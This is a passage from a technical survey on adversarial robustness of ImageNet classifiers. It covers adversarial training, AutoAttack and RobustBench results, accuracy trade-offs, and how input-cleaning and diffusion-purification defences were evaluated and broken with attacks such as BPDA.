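| PGD | 90 | 10 | 1,268 million | 14.7 days |
| PGD, short schedule | 10 | 5 | 77 million | 21 hours |
| PGD, long schedule | 300 | 3 | 1,537 million | 17.8 days |

*When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) used the short schedule, stopping after 10 epochs to save time. Three of the strongest networks compared in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) were trained on the long one. Real training times differ because large networks take much longer to compute each gradient than small ones.

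These are the times for one run, and developers usually need several runs to find good settings. This is practical on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, each with about a fiftieth as many pixel values as a 224 by 224 colour image. So most defences of this period had results on CIFAR-10, but few had them on ImageNet.

*EasyRobust* (2025), a toolkit for training robust classifiers, still reported a shortage of pre-trained robust ImageNet models. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) suggests that a large developer could pay for adversarial training once and recover the expense by licensing the model. It shows in theory that robustness can carry over to new tasks without further adversarial training, but only for a very simple kind of transformer on artificial data.

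### Adversarial logit pairing and the longer attack

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* brought PGD training to ImageNet in March 2018, using Inception v3 so that readers could compare the results with those of Kurakin and colleagues. It also proposed adding a term to the training loss that penalised differences between the logits (the class scores before the network turns them into probabilities) for a clean image and those for its attacked version. The paper claimed that this gave substantial robustness to white-box attacks.

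The claim stood for about four months, until *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) tested it with longer attacks. The original evaluation code ran PGD for 20 steps, and increasing this to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. The paper then used its own PGD attack, with up to 1,000 steps. At a budget of 16/255, this attack made the model predict the target class on 98.6% of images, and the model classified only 0.6% correctly.

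Plots of the loss on a single image showed that the attack still converged on the network trained with logit pairing, but needed more steps. The training had slowed the attack without removing the adversarial examples.

Computing time does not justify the short test, because a 1,000-step attack on 1,000 images takes a million gradient computations, fewer than one epoch of ordinary ImageNet training.

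*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) re-examined adversarial logit pairing and two related methods that need no attacked images: clean logit pairing, which compares the scores of two clean images, and logit squeezing, which penalises large scores. The two related methods distorted the loss surface, which made gradient attacks less effective without making the networks truly more robust. The networks from *Adversarial Logit Pairing* were somewhat more robust, but not drastically more than networks given adversarial training alone.

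Unlike random resizing and padding, logit pairing uses no randomness at test time, and its gradients are exact, but PGD with default settings still gave a misleading result. The 2018 re-examination recommended trying many combinations of PGD settings and many random starting points. This is sound advice, but it leaves each evaluator to decide how thorough to be.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack (Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, 2020) takes most of those decisions away from the evaluator by running four attacks in turn with fixed settings. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) explains that each attack runs only on the images still classified correctly after the earlier attacks. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

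The sequence begins with a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size while maximising the cross-entropy loss. This removes a common source of error, because a badly chosen step size can make a weak network look robust.

An attack that uses the gradient of the cross-entropy loss can fail when a network's class scores are far apart. Suppose the true class scores 5 and the next highest class scores 3. Multiplying all the scores by 100 wouldn't change the network's predictions, but it would widen the gap between those two scores to 200, and the probability of every class except the true one would be about 10⁻⁸⁷ or less. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds numbers that small to zero, so the gradient becomes zero and doesn't show the attack how to change the image.

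AutoAttack therefore runs its version of PGD again with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{Z_y-\max_{i\ne y}Z_i}{Z_{\pi_1}-Z_{\pi_3}}$$

Each Z is a class score, y is the true class, and π₁ and π₃ are the classes with the highest and third-highest scores. In the example, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and it stays at −0.5 when every score is multiplied by 100. The loss becomes positive when a wrong class scores higher than the true one. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) notes that the current version of AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss, which pushes towards a chosen wrong class.

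The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack then searches for the smallest change to the image that changes the network's prediction, much as DeepFool does, and succeeds if that change fits within the budget. Square Attack runs last and uses no gradients. It alters randomly placed square patches of the image and keeps the changes that move the network closer to a misclassification. If it succeeds on many images after the three gradient attacks have failed, the network is probably masking its gradients.

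The RobustBench code page gives an example of the sequence on a CIFAR-10 network that classified 46 of 50 clean images correctly. The attack with cross-entropy fooled the network on 19 of these, and the attack with the logits ratio fooled it on one more, leaving 26 of 50, or 52%. A standard PGD attack had left 58%. With only 50 images, each one counts for two percentage points, so the example is weak evidence of how large the difference usually is.

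*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that Croce and Hein re-evaluated more than 50 defended networks with AutoAttack and obtained lower accuracy for all but one, often by more than 10 percentage points. It also cites a newer attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences.

### RobustBench and the defences it leaves out

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its maintainers run the test themselves instead of relying on developers' figures. The ImageNet ranking uses a maximum-norm budget of 4/255. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls RobustBench the reference benchmark for adversarial robustness.

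A fixed set of attacks cannot test every kind of defence fairly, so Croce and colleagues admit only classifiers that have useful gradients, give the same answer every time, and do not solve an optimisation problem for each image. Many of the defences broken in 2018 would not qualify. Thermometer encoding has zero gradients almost everywhere because it rounds pixel values, and Defense-GAN runs an optimisation to find a replacement for each image.

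Random resizing and padding breaks the rule against randomness. Croce and colleagues justify this rule on the grounds that even attacks with EOT are sometimes too weak against random defences, and that robust accuracy means something slightly different for a classifier whose answers vary than for a deterministic one. Such defences need adaptive attacks, which take time and nobody has managed to standardise.

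The rule is about measurement. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that randomness can help to produce robustness certificates, as in randomised smoothing, and they have promised to relax the rules if a reliable standard test appears. Until then, a randomised defence's absence from the ranking is not evidence for or against its robustness.

AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of networks that satisfy the rules, so it flags results that look unreliable. In one case, Square Attack lowered a network's accuracy by more than 10 points after the gradient attacks had finished, and AutoAttack's final figure was 18.5%. When Croce and colleagues reran Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.4%. The leaderboard also accepts results from outside attacks and records the lowest accuracy found.

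### How robust accuracy on ImageNet doubled

The first large ImageNet efforts after logit pairing relied on computing power. In 2019, Cihang Xie, who had proposed random resizing and padding, and other colleagues trained networks against long PGD attacks. They also added feature denoising, which uses extra layers to smooth the network's internal features, because an attack shows up there as noise. According to *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022), related work by Xie and Alan Yuille in 2019 assumed a targeted attacker. A targeted attacker is easier to defend against than the untargeted attacker at 4/255 that has since become usual on ImageNet.

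*Adversarial Training for Free!* saved computation by updating the weights and the attack from the same backward pass. The method trains on each batch several times in a row and makes fewer passes over the data to compensate. With four repeats, it makes a quarter as many passes, so the total computation stays close to that of ordinary training.

The smaller budget probably helped too. An attack needs fewer corrections over a distance of 4/255 than over 16/255, so training can use fewer steps. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* used two-step attacks in training and 40-step attacks in testing. The four main networks that Reznik and colleagues tested were all trained on three-step attacks.

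The code page of Croce and colleagues lists 29 defended ImageNet classifiers and one undefended one. These entries show how accuracy has changed since 2019. Years refer to publication or first release.

| Year | Network and training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | ResNet-50, undefended | 76.5% | 0.0% |
| 2019 | ResNet-50, *Robustness* library | 62.6% | 29.2% |
| 2020 | ResNet-50, single-step training by Wong and colleagues | 55.6% | 26.2% |
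| 2020 | ResNet-50, *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* | 64.0% | 35.0% |
| 2022 | Swin-B, *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* | 74.7% | 38.3% |
| 2022 | XCiT-L12, *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* | 73.8% | 47.6% |
| 2023 | Swin-B, *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness* | 76.2% | 56.2% |
| 2023 | ConvNeXt-L, same study | 78.0% | 58.5% |
| 2023 | Swin-L, same study | 78.9% | 59.6% |
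| 2023 | Swin-L, MIMIR | 78.6% | 59.7% |

The single-step network's accuracy under AutoAttack is only four points lower than Wong and colleagues measured under PGD, and three points lower than that of the 2019 network with the same architecture.

Better architectures explain part of the later progress. In *EasyRobust*, a small vision transformer beat a ResNet-50 of similar size by 4.3 points under AutoAttack and by 1.3 points on clean images. VGG13, a much older convolutional design, reached only 23.1% under attack.

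The way a network is trained seems to matter more. Two groups' versions of Swin-B, a base-size Swin transformer, differ by 18 points under AutoAttack. The weaker one was trained for 10 epochs. The stronger one comes from a study that also included Swin-L, for which Reznik and colleagues describe a 300-epoch schedule with stronger augmentation (random changes that make the training images more varied). If the stronger Swin-B was trained the same way, longer training and stronger augmentation are the most likely reasons for the gap, though better pre-trained weights could also have contributed.

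Changes to the training method gave smaller gains. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* tested two changes together, which raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a plain vision transformer from 28.8% to 34.6%, but that of Swin-B only from 37.9% to 38.6%. The paper presented the Swin-B result as a new record for ImageNet in October 2022, but XCiT-L12, a vision transformer published a month earlier, is now nine points higher on the leaderboard.

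Extra data gives a clear advantage in both clean and robust accuracy when training is adversarial, according to Croce and colleagues. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) found that convolutional networks pre-trained on enormous image collections without adversarial training had similar or lower robust accuracy than networks without this pre-training. The survey *Adversarial Training* (2024) lists *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), which applied adversarial training to datasets larger than ImageNet.

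### Accuracy at 4/255 today

In May 2026, the two leading ImageNet entries on the RobustBench code page were both Swin-L networks, with robust accuracies of 59.68% and 59.56%. RobustBench tests ImageNet classifiers on 5,000 images, so the two scores differ by six images, far too few to say which network is more robust. The sampling error on each score is about 1.4 points either way.

Reznik and colleagues report results for many of the same networks on a different sample of 1,000 validation images, including results against PGD with 100 steps.

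| Network | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | AutoAttack on RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L, *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness* | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% | 59.6% |
| Swin-L, MIMIR | 79.0% | 64.4% | 61.4% | 59.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L, *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness* | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| XCiT-L12 | 75.8% | 52.1% | 49.6% | 47.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% | not listed |
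| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% | not listed |

Accuracy under AutoAttack is about two or three percentage points higher on the smaller sample than on RobustBench, and the two Swin-L networks swap places in the ranking. The smaller sample is probably a little easier. It is therefore fair to say that the leading networks reach about 60%, but giving the figure to one decimal place would not mean much.

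Accuracy under AutoAttack and under 100-step PGD differs by at most 4.3 points for the networks in the table, and the two attacks ranked 17 further networks almost identically. The small gap is good evidence that the leading networks are not simply slowing down gradient attacks. With logit pairing, by contrast, accuracy kept falling as the attack grew longer.

RobustBench does not report accuracy under FGSM. For a given network and budget, this accuracy should lie between the clean accuracy and the accuracy under a long PGD attack, since a long attack nearly always does at least as much damage as a single step. For the Swin-L trained with MIMIR, that range is 64.4% to 79.0% at 4/255. The undefended Inception v3 of Kurakin and colleagues had 39.0% accuracy under FGSM at that budget.

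The ranking may not include the best networks. Its newest ImageNet entry dates from September 2024, and *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* is missing from the ranking. As of August 2025, nobody had changed the RobustBench code since March, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. The top row is best read as the highest accuracy the maintainers have confirmed.

### The price in clean accuracy

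Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy but seldom compare it with that of an undefended network of the same architecture. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, made this comparison for every model on RobustBench. On ImageNet, the robust networks were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on clean images than undefended networks of the same or the closest available architecture.

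The true average loss is probably slightly larger. Bunzel counts 30 robust ImageNet models, but the average clean accuracy of 73.12% matches the RobustBench list only if the undefended ResNet-50 is included. Without it, the average loss rises to about 8.8 points. The largest loss, 20.5 points, is consistent with the single-step network of Wong and colleagues.

The ten most robust ImageNet networks lose less accuracy on clean images, averaging 77.9%. That is 4.6 points below the median undefended classifier trained without extra data, and 13 points below the best undefended classifier, which reaches 91.0%.

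Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Take the 2020 ResNet-50, with 64.0% clean and 35.0% robust accuracy, and the undefended one, with 76.5% and 0%. If a share p of all images carries an attack at 4/255, the robust network gives more correct answers in total only when

$$64.0(1-p)+35.0\,p>76.5(1-p)$$

This requires p to be above about 26%. A user facing rare attacks would get more correct answers from the undefended network, unless mistakes on attacked images do much more harm than ordinary ones. (They often will, since the attacker chooses where to strike.)

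Better training may not remove the trade-off completely. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* finds that, in its simple setting, adversarial pre-training can lower clean accuracy even with unlimited data. However, very small perturbation budgets can avoid this loss. In *RobustART* (2021), a partial form of adversarial training with a budget of only 0.5/255 improved the clean accuracy of transformers but lowered that of convolutional networks.

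Croce and colleagues found that robust networks also tend to be underconfident, assigning their answers lower probabilities than their accuracy justifies. This matters to anyone who uses those probabilities to decide when to trust the classifier.

### Larger budgets and other kinds of change

The 2016 and 2018 ImageNet defences aimed at budgets of up to 16/255, four times the current standard. Accuracy falls quickly as the budget grows. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained and tested a ResNet-50 at each of several budgets, it lost about ten points for every extra 2/255. The leading networks are more robust than this ResNet-50, but their results at 4/255 do not imply robustness at 16/255. CIFAR-10 classifiers do better even at 8/255, twice the standard ImageNet budget, where the highest listed accuracy is 73.7%.

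Training against attacks under one norm also leaves a network vulnerable under others. In training at 4/255, no pixel value changes by more than four steps out of 255. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 2 on the 0-to-1 scale could change just 100 values by 0.2 each, or 51 steps. This change has a third of the ℓ2 length of an FGSM perturbation at 4/255, yet every altered value moves far more than any did in training.

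Talluri summarises a benchmark that tested 16 networks against nine attacks at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack, accuracy fell below that of random guessing. In Talluri's own tests on CIFAR-10, average robustness across several kinds of attack was 23.5 points higher than worst-case robustness. These results include no figure for ImageNet, where the larger number of classes should make defence even harder.

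Robustness to attacks also does not ensure robustness to ordinary image damage. In RobustBench's separate ImageNet ranking for noise, blur, weather and similar corruptions, an adversarially trained WideResNet-50-2 (a wider version of ResNet-50) scores 36.1%, while an undefended ResNet-50 scores 39.5%. On CIFAR-10, an undefended network kept 74.4% accuracy under heavy fog and three robust ones kept only 22.0–38.8%, but Croce and colleagues report that adversarial training helps on average over all the corruptions.

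### Images that divide robust networks

Reznik and colleagues tested whether networks that resist small changes to an image also categorise images more as people do. They searched for inputs to BigGAN, an image generator, that produced pictures two robust classifiers confidently assigned to different classes, such as lion and race car.

They made 1,008 such images from all pairings of four networks: ResNet-101, ViT-B/16, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, ten per image. A person's answer matched the majority choice of the image's other viewers 85.0–86.8% of the time, so the images were usually clear enough to people. The four networks agreed with people's answers only 48.6–51.3% of the time.

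That result is less damning than it looks. The two networks in a pair always give opposite answers, so a person who agrees with one disagrees with the other, and the average had to be 50%. An individual network could still have scored well above that. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose judgements followed a single network's, that network scored about 85–88%. None of the four networks came close to that score in the real experiment.

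The 17 other robust networks give a fairer comparison because the search had not targeted them. Their judgements matched those of individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher accuracy under PGD did not match people's judgements significantly more often.

This is consistent with the robust accuracies on RobustBench, because adversarial training controls a network's answers only within a small distance of real photographs, and the generated pictures could fall outside it. Reznik and colleagues conclude that further gains on RobustBench should not be expected to bring classifiers closer to human judgement by themselves.

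## Cleaning the input before classification, from JPEG to diffusion models

Input cleaning tries to remove the perturbation from an image before it is classified. Unlike adversarial training, it doesn't change the classifier, so in principle it can protect any existing network. On ImageNet, classifiers protected by filters or trained denoisers lost all their accuracy once attackers took the cleaning into account. Cleaning with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, did about as well at 4/255 as adversarial training of the same small network. But those tests were short, because attacking such a defence takes so much computation.

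### Five transformations

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, put five transformations in front of a ResNet-50.

| Transformation | What it does | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping and rescaling | Enlarges random pieces of the image and averages the predictions | 30 crops of 90 × 90 pixels from 224 × 224 |
| Bit-depth reduction | Rounds colour values to a few levels | 3 bits, or 8 levels |
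| JPEG compression | Discards fine detail | Quality 75 out of 100 |
| Total variance minimisation | Keeps random pixels and rebuilds a smooth image around them | Keeps about half the pixels |
| Image quilting | Rebuilds the image from pieces of clean photographs | 5 × 5 patches from a store of one million |

Total variance minimisation looks for an image z that matches the input x at the kept pixels but otherwise varies as little as possible:

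$$\min_{z}\;\|M\odot(z-x)\|_2+\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(z)$$

Here M is 1 for a kept pixel and 0 for a dropped one, TV adds up the differences between neighbouring rows and columns, and λ is 0.03. Adversarial perturbations usually vary from pixel to pixel, so smoothing removes much of them. Quilting goes further because its output contains no pixel that the attacker has altered, but the attacker still influences which patches it picks.

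Guo and colleagues claimed that their best defences stopped 60% of attacks by someone who knew the network but not the transformation, and 90% of attacks by someone who knew neither. Athalye and colleagues describe the claim as over 60% accuracy for the strongest defences at the smallest budget, a normalised ℓ2 distance of 0.01, and they reproduced it on Inception v3. At that budget, the change is 1% as long as the image when both are treated as vectors.

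The next table gives accuracy at a larger distance of 0.06, which is a root-mean-square change of about 8/255 for an image with a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5. The attacker had access to the network, which Guo and colleagues had trained on transformed images, but did not know about the transformation. The last column is for the ensemble-trained network that Tramèr and colleagues released.

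| Attack | Cropping | Total variance | Quilting | Ensemble training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 66.3% | 69.7% | 80.3% |
| FGSM | 49.5% | 31.4% | 39.6% | 69.2% |
| Iterative FGSM | 43.9% | 41.0% | 33.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepFool | 44.9% | 44.7% | 34.5% | 1.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 41.1% | 48.4% | 30.5% | 22.2% |

The comparison favours the transformations, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge, because the attacker knew everything about the ensemble-trained network but only part of the other defences. Under total variance minimisation, all three iterative attacks did less damage than FGSM at the same average distance. This suggests their perturbations were fragile, much like those that failed when Xie and colleagues resized the image.

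Guo and colleagues criticised earlier defences for violating Kerckhoffs' principle, but kept the transformation secret from the attacker in their own experiments. They expected total variance minimisation and quilting to withstand a better-informed attacker because both are random and hard to differentiate through. They argued that a median filter would be weak because an attacker can compute gradients through it.

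### Backward pass differentiable approximation

Athalye and colleagues found a way round the missing gradients. Write g for the transformation and f for the classifier. A cleaning step has to leave ordinary images looking much the same, so g(x) is close to x, and the derivative of g should be roughly that of a function that does nothing. The attacker can therefore use

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}}\approx\nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

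The attacker cleans the current image with the real transformation, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and applies that gradient to the uncleaned one. This is the simplest case of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). In general, the attacker runs the real defence in the forward pass and replaces any step without a useful derivative with a smooth substitute in the backward pass.

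Bit-depth reduction shows why this works. Eight evenly spaced levels are about 36 steps apart on the 0–255 scale, so a pixel value of 93 rounds to 109. Changing it to 92 still gives 109, so the true derivative is zero. But if BPDA lowers the value a little at each step, the value passes the boundary at 91 and rounds to 73 instead. With a budget of 4, only about 11% of values are close enough to a boundary to cross it in the chosen direction, but each one that does moves by 36, so the average change after rounding is still about 4.

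BPDA's approximate gradients are slightly wrong, so it often needs more steps than an ordinary attack. It also has to keep the real transformation in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute in the forward pass too, the attack was many times weaker against thermometer encoding and failed completely against PixelDefend.

Against Guo and colleagues' defences, they used BPDA for JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction, averaged gradients over random draws (EOT) for cropping, and combined the two methods for total variance minimisation and quilting. The attack reached its target class on 100% of images and reduced the accuracy of the strongest defence to 0%, at the smallest budget Guo and colleagues had considered. The root-mean-square change was about 0.005, or 1.3 steps out of 255. (The paper also gives 0.05 in one place, but only 0.005 fits a normalised distance of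 0.01.)

Guo and colleagues replied that the defence might be stronger if the attacker did not know the exact quilting process, which amounts to relying on secrecy.

### The guided denoiser

The winner of the NIPS 2017 competition used a neural network to clean the image. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, first trained a network to predict the perturbation and subtract it, minimising the remaining pixel error. At a budget of 16/255, this denoiser removed over 60% of the pixel error on attacks computed with knowledge of the classifier, but accuracy did not improve because the small remaining error grew as it passed through the classifier's layers.

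They therefore changed the loss to compare what the classifier computes from the two images:

$$L=\|f_l(\hat{x})-f_l(x)\|_1$$

where x is the clean image, x̂ is the denoised one and f_l is the output of layer l, either the last convolutional layer or the class scores. Training used 30,000 photographs and 210,000 attacked versions of them, far less than ensemble adversarial training needs. The table gives accuracy for Inception v3, with the class-score version of the denoiser in the last row.

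| Defence | Clean | Attacks using the classifier, 4/255 | Same, 16/255 | Transfer from Inception v4, 4/255 | Same, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| Pixel-loss denoiser | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| Ensemble training | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 72.4% | 62.0% |
| Guided denoiser | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |

The guided denoiser's output differed more from the clean image in pixel values than the attacked image did. Liao and colleagues concluded that the denoiser partly cancels the adversarial perturbation and partly adds another that helps the classifier.

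They called the attacks in the middle columns white-box, but conceded in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the correct term, because the attacker had access to the classifier but ignored the denoiser. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked the denoiser and classifier together. The denoiser is differentiable and uses no randomness, so an attacker can treat it as a few extra layers of the classifier. Unmodified PGD reduced accuracy to 0% at 4/255 and reached its target class every time.

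The same study broke Pixel Deflection, which replaces random pixels with nearby ones and then smooths the result. BPDA reduced its accuracy to 0% at 4/255. Targeted attacks succeeded on 97% of images, with an attack counted as successful only if it worked in nine draws out of ten.

Liao and colleagues argued that white-box attacks are unlikely in practice and that resistance to transfer attacks matters more. *CAAD 2018*, a paper on a later attack competition, treats the 2017 result as evidence of robustness to existing transfer attacks. The average score supports this reading, but the denoiser's result under its worst attack does not. Athalye and Carlini reply that any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place. In their experience, defences that fail against white-box attacks also tend to fail against black-box ones.

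### Generative models as cleaners

A generative model learns what ordinary images look like, so it might remove perturbations it wasn't trained on. PixelDefend, one of the nine defences from 2018, works this way. Its inventors claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 0.031 and dismissed attacks on the whole system, arguing that gradients would vanish and the computation would take too long. BPDA avoided both problems and reduced accuracy to 9%.

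Defense-GAN replaces each image with the most similar one that a generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's outputs, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. In practice, the defence's search is imperfect and altered these examples, so a second attack succeeded on only 45% of images. A model of natural-looking images therefore protects a classifier only if the classifier labels nearly all such images correctly.

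### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model learns to remove random noise. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used only the last part of this process to clean attacked images, a method they call DiffPure. It first mixes the attacked image x_a with noise z:

$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,z,\qquad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)$$

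As t* goes from 0 to 1, α falls from 1 to nearly 0, so a larger t* means more noise. The diffusion model then runs backwards from t* to 0, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

For ImageNet, Nie and colleagues chose t* = 0.15. With the usual noise schedule and pixel scaling, α is then about 0.79. Relative to an image with pixel values from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.26, more than 16 times a perturbation of 4/255. They prove that adding noise never moves the distributions of clean and attacked images further apart, but this does not establish how close the distributions are at t* = 0.15. Too much noise also destroys the content of the image. In their CIFAR-10 tests, clean accuracy fell steadily as t* grew, while robust accuracy rose and then fell.

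The table compares DiffPure on ImageNet with the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture among those in the DiffPure paper. The attack was AutoAttack at 4/255, with 20 random draws per gradient for DiffPure.

| Network | DiffPure, clean | DiffPure, attacked | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.8% | 40.9% | 64.0% | 37.9% |
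| WideResNet-50-2 | 71.2% | 44.4% | 68.5% | 39.3% |
| DeiT-S | 73.6% | 43.2% | 66.5% | 35.5% |

Nie and colleagues measured robust accuracy on 512 images, so the sampling error is about four percentage points either way. The comparison figure for DeiT-S under attack comes from another paper and probably from different images.

DiffPure is not specific to one kind of attack. On CIFAR-10, a network trained against maximum-norm attacks kept 4.8% accuracy under slight spatial distortions of the image, while DiffPure kept 55.0%.

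### Why the gradients are hard to obtain

To get the gradient of the whole defence, an attacker has to backpropagate through every denoising step. In *DiffAttack*, Kang, Song and Li (2023) identify three obstacles to this. First, hundreds of passes through a network with tens of layers add up to thousands of layers, so the gradient can vanish or explode. If each of 150 steps shrank it by 5%, less than a two-thousandth would remain, and if each enlarged it by 5%, it would grow about 1,500 times. Second, ordinary backpropagation needs the intermediate values of every step, which takes a lot of memory. Third, the defence draws fresh noise each time it runs, so two gradients for the same image can differ.

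BPDA with the identity function as its substitute avoids the long gradient calculation through a diffusion model, but it works poorly because it assumes that the cleaned image g(x) is close to the input x. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that this assumption does not hold for diffusion models, which noticeably altered the structure of clean images, whereas JPEG compression and simple filters left them nearly unchanged.

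Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which obtains the gradient by solving a second equation along the denoising path. This uses constant memory, but its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead removed the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps and computed the gradient of this shorter "surrogate process" directly. They then used the resulting images against the full defence.

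The table gives DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under four attacks.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.5% |
| PGD with EOT, adjoint gradients | 74.4% |
| AutoAttack, surrogate gradients | 63.6% |
| PGD with EOT, surrogate gradients | 46.8% |

Nie and colleagues had reported 70.6% under AutoAttack, so the better attack removed about a third of the claimed robustness. GDMP, a related defence that steers the cleaned image towards the input image, fell from 75.6% under BPDA to 24.1%. The steering reduced robustness, probably because pulling the output back towards the attacked image also preserves the perturbation. GDMP kept 38.4% without steering and only 6.9% with a stronger form of it, although that form had the highest clean accuracy.

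Kang and colleagues compute gradients through the full diffusion process. Their method stores only the image at each step, then works backwards and recomputes one step at a time, so it holds the intermediate values of only one step at once. They also give the attack a second goal of pushing the images produced during denoising away from those at the same noise level produced while adding noise. This provides a useful gradient at many points in the process instead of only at the end.

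### ImageNet results after the re-evaluation

Lee and Kim also tested ResNet-50 defences on ImageNet at 4/255. They attacked every network with 20 steps of PGD, averaging over 20 draws per step for the two purification methods.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step training by Wong and colleagues | 53.8% | 28.0% |
| *Robustness* library | 62.4% | 33.2% |
| *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* | 63.9% | 39.1% |
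| DiffPure | 71.5% | 38.7% |
| Lee and Kim's purification | 70.7% | 42.2% |

DiffPure's lead over the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 disappeared, though it stayed more than seven points ahead on clean images. Lee and Kim's own method led by three points, which is within the sampling error of a 512-image test. It cleans each image eight times in a row, starting with small amounts of noise, and combines ten such runs, for a total of 6,200 denoising steps per image.

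On CIFAR-10, the same study found that purification did clearly worse than adversarial training. With one common architecture, the best adversarially trained network kept 66.0% accuracy under PGD, compared with 55.8% for Lee and Kim's purification and 46.8% for DiffPure. But Lee and Kim used 200 attack steps against purification on CIFAR-10 and only 20 on ImageNet, so the better ImageNet result may be partly due to the shorter attack.

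Kang and colleagues report that their attack lowers robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 by more than 10% compared with earlier attacks. If that means percentage points and applies to the 40.9% that Nie and colleagues reported for ResNet-50, robust accuracy would fall to about 31% or less, below that of the adversarially trained network.

Combining adversarial training with purification lowered accuracy under the stronger attack. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 69.0% accuracy by itself, 58.2% with moderate purification in front of it, and 53.0% with more. Nie and colleagues, who tested with AutoAttack and adjoint gradients, had found that the combination improved robustness.

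### Claims and attacks since 2025

Papers on newer purifiers mostly use the same short test. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) used 512 images, citing the heavy computation that adaptive attacks require and five earlier papers that did the same. On ImageNet, its attacks again ran for 20 steps.

*NAPPure* (2025) extends purification to changes other than added noise. The paper tests the method on 512 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50, under blurring, a 50 × 50 pixel patch, geometric distortion and ordinary perturbations of up to 4/255. It claims an overall improvement of 8.19% over DiffPure. DiffPure was not designed for three of these four kinds of attack, so the overall gain is weak evidence of better robustness at 4/255.

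*NADD* (2026) argues that earlier purifiers add so little noise, in order to preserve clean images, that they are weak against strong attacks. But Kang and colleagues found that a longer diffusion process lowered clean accuracy and that a moderate length was the most robust.

The DiffBreak attack (Kassis and colleagues, 2025) makes broad, smooth changes to an image instead of fine-grained ones. It limits the change by a perceptual measure of how different the image looks, rather than by how far each pixel value moves. *TARO* (2026) reports that this attack reduced a version of DiffPure to 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, in a test with 64 images, 100 attack steps and 20 draws per step. DiffPure relies on noise to drown out small local patterns, and a smooth change across the whole picture is much harder to drown out. The result can't be compared with accuracy at 8/255, because the attack does not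 keep to that limit on pixel changes. *TARO* also claims that the purifier it proposes remains substantially more robust, but new defences have often done well in their inventors' tests.

### What an attack costs

An exact gradient through a purifier with 150 denoising steps needs 150 forward and backward passes through the diffusion network. A 20-step attack with 20 draws per step therefore needs 60,000 passes for one image, or about 31 million for 512 images. Running the attack for 200 steps, as Lee and Kim did on CIFAR-10, would take about 310 million passes for the same images. That is nearly three times the number of gradient computations in ordinary ImageNet training, and each would go through a much larger network than a ResNet-50.

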